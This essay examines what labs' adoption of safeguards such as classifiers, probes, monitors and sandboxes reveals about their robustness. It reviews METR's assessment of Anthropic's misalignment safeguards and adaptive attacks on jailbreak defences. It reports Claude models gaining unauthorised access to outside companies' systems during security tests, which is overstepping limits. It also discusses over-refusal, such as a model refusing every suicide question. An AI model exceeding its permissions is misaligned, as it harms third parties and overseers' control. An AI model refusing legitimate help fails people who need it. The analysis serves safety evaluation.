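A lab is less likely to adopt a weak method when adopting it has serious drawbacks. Anthropic's biology classifiers are an example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply to a critic, reprinted by Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that Anthropic had to accept significant false alarms in order to miss very few dangerous requests. He said other companies sometimes competed with Anthropic by advertising models that were more permissive about biology. He also wrote that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had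 stronger cyber safeguards.

A company that accepts such costs presumably believes its classifiers stop something. But Amodei was defending his company's record, and even a mediocre classifier can catch more threats if its developer accepts more false alarms. The costs are therefore better evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes the risk than of how robust its classifiers are.

The same reasoning applies to three cases from the public record:

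- xAI named circuit breakers in a draft and later dropped them. Both steps are very weak evidence about the method, because listing a possible safeguard costs almost nothing and xAI gave no reason for the removal.
- Google deployed probes although its researchers knew that their techniques did little against adaptive attacks. This is good evidence that probes are affordable and almost none that they are robust.
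- Anthropic deployed its Constitutional Classifiers after long red teaming, which makes this the strongest of the three. Most of the strength comes from the published test results, though, and a reader who knows them learns little more about robustness from the decision to deploy.

### Why labs adopt weak methods and pass over good ones

The most obvious reason to adopt a weak method is that it costs little, especially as one layer among several. If one safeguard misses 10% of attacks, a second misses 40%, and they fail independently, only 4% of attacks get past both, so the weaker safeguard stops 60% of the attacks the first one missed. If the second safeguard misses every attack that the first one misses, it adds nothing. A lab that expects the failures to be mostly independent can sensibly deploy a method it would never rely on alone.

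Publicity and compliance may also lead developers to adopt weak methods. A company facing criticism can announce a new safeguard long before anyone knows how well it works. Developers choose their own safeguards under the Californian and European rules, so a lab can point to several defences without showing that they are the best available.

A lab's own tests can also mislead it. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic warned that existing safety evaluations can be easy to manipulate and that small choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice, can change the results. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that only counted refusals, but it would fail a person in crisis. Anthropic also advised developers to test long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may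 respond badly by the fifth. A lab that tested only single messages could adopt a defence without discovering that weakness.

Labs can have good reasons to pass over a method that looks more robust. Kramár and colleagues tried a variant of their selected probe. The variant missed 23% of adaptive attacks, about half as many as the selected probe, and had a slightly lower overall error. They did not focus on it because its results were much less certain. A product team might make the same choice, since it has to predict how a safeguard will behave before millions of people use it.

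The cost of integration, the wish for secrecy and poor timing can also count against a good method. If researchers publish it just after a lab has settled the training plan for its next model, the lab may not be able to use it until the model after that, and something newer may have replaced it by then.

### METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards

Safeguards that a lab runs every day can still be inadequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic based its argument partly on its beliefs about its models and partly on safeguards it already used on them internally. These included monitors that check the models' activity afterwards, sandboxes that limit what the models can reach, and classifiers that can block their actions.

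Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

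The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but the reviewers said that it made no redactions and that its feedback did not change their conclusions.

The review shows why deployment cannot establish whether a safeguard is sufficient. If the risk is low mainly because today's models can do only limited harm, the same safeguards could become inadequate with the next model, even if they worked exactly as before. Anthropic listed the possibility of sudden changes in capabilities with scale among the limitations of its assessment. Because the review concerned misalignment, it is not evidence about how well Anthropic's classifiers resist jailbreaks.

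### Better evidence of maturity

Other kinds of evidence are more useful than a single lab's decision to adopt a method. The list below puts measurements of a safeguard's performance first and inferences from labs' choices last.

1. **Independent adaptive testing.** Skilled outsiders who know the design, have time to adjust their attacks and can publish what they find come closest to measuring robustness directly.
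2. **Refusal rates on real traffic.** These show whether ordinary users can live with the safeguard.
3. **Incident records.** These cover real misuse, but only the part that somebody noticed.
4. **Repeated use across model generations.** A lab that keeps a safeguard through several releases has had several chances to drop it.
5. **Uptake by several developers.** This is most useful if the developers decided separately.

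Independent testing depends on access, which companies control. For a review in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Later that year, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how fast its AI development was moving. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the resulting report, saying the evidence was proprietary and could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

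Testers of jailbreak defences have an advantage because they can attack a released product as ordinary customers. They can also settle some questions more clearly, since one confirmed answer would disprove a company's claim that nobody can get its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complained that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can verify or falsify, but she was writing about the danger of losing control of AI, for which no settled measurements exist.

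Readers need to consider refusal rates together with attack results, since a safeguard that does nothing never refuses anyone. Usually only the developer can measure refusal rates on real traffic, so outsiders have to trust its figures or persuade it to let an auditor check them. The developer's choice of traffic also matters, because a low rate across all users could hide a high one among biologists.

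A clean incident record may reflect a poor search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, which the company came across in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no others as serious. These incidents did not involve jailbreaks, but a company looking for successful jailbreaks has the same problem, and an attacker has more reason to hide them.

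Repeated use is better evidence that a safeguard is affordable and maintainable than that it is robust. A lab might keep a weak filter for years because it costs little to run and removing it would look bad. The evidence is stronger when the lab reports how the safeguard performed on each new model and what changes it needed.

Adoption by several developers is weaker evidence of a method's maturity if they influenced each other. With the invented figures from the original example, adoption by two labs that decided independently would raise the estimate of robustness from 30% to 63%. If the second lab copied the first, the estimate would stay at 46%, where the first lab's adoption had put it. Google and Anthropic both use probes against cyber misuse, but Google's researchers had read Anthropic's work on probes, so their decisions count for less than two independent ones.
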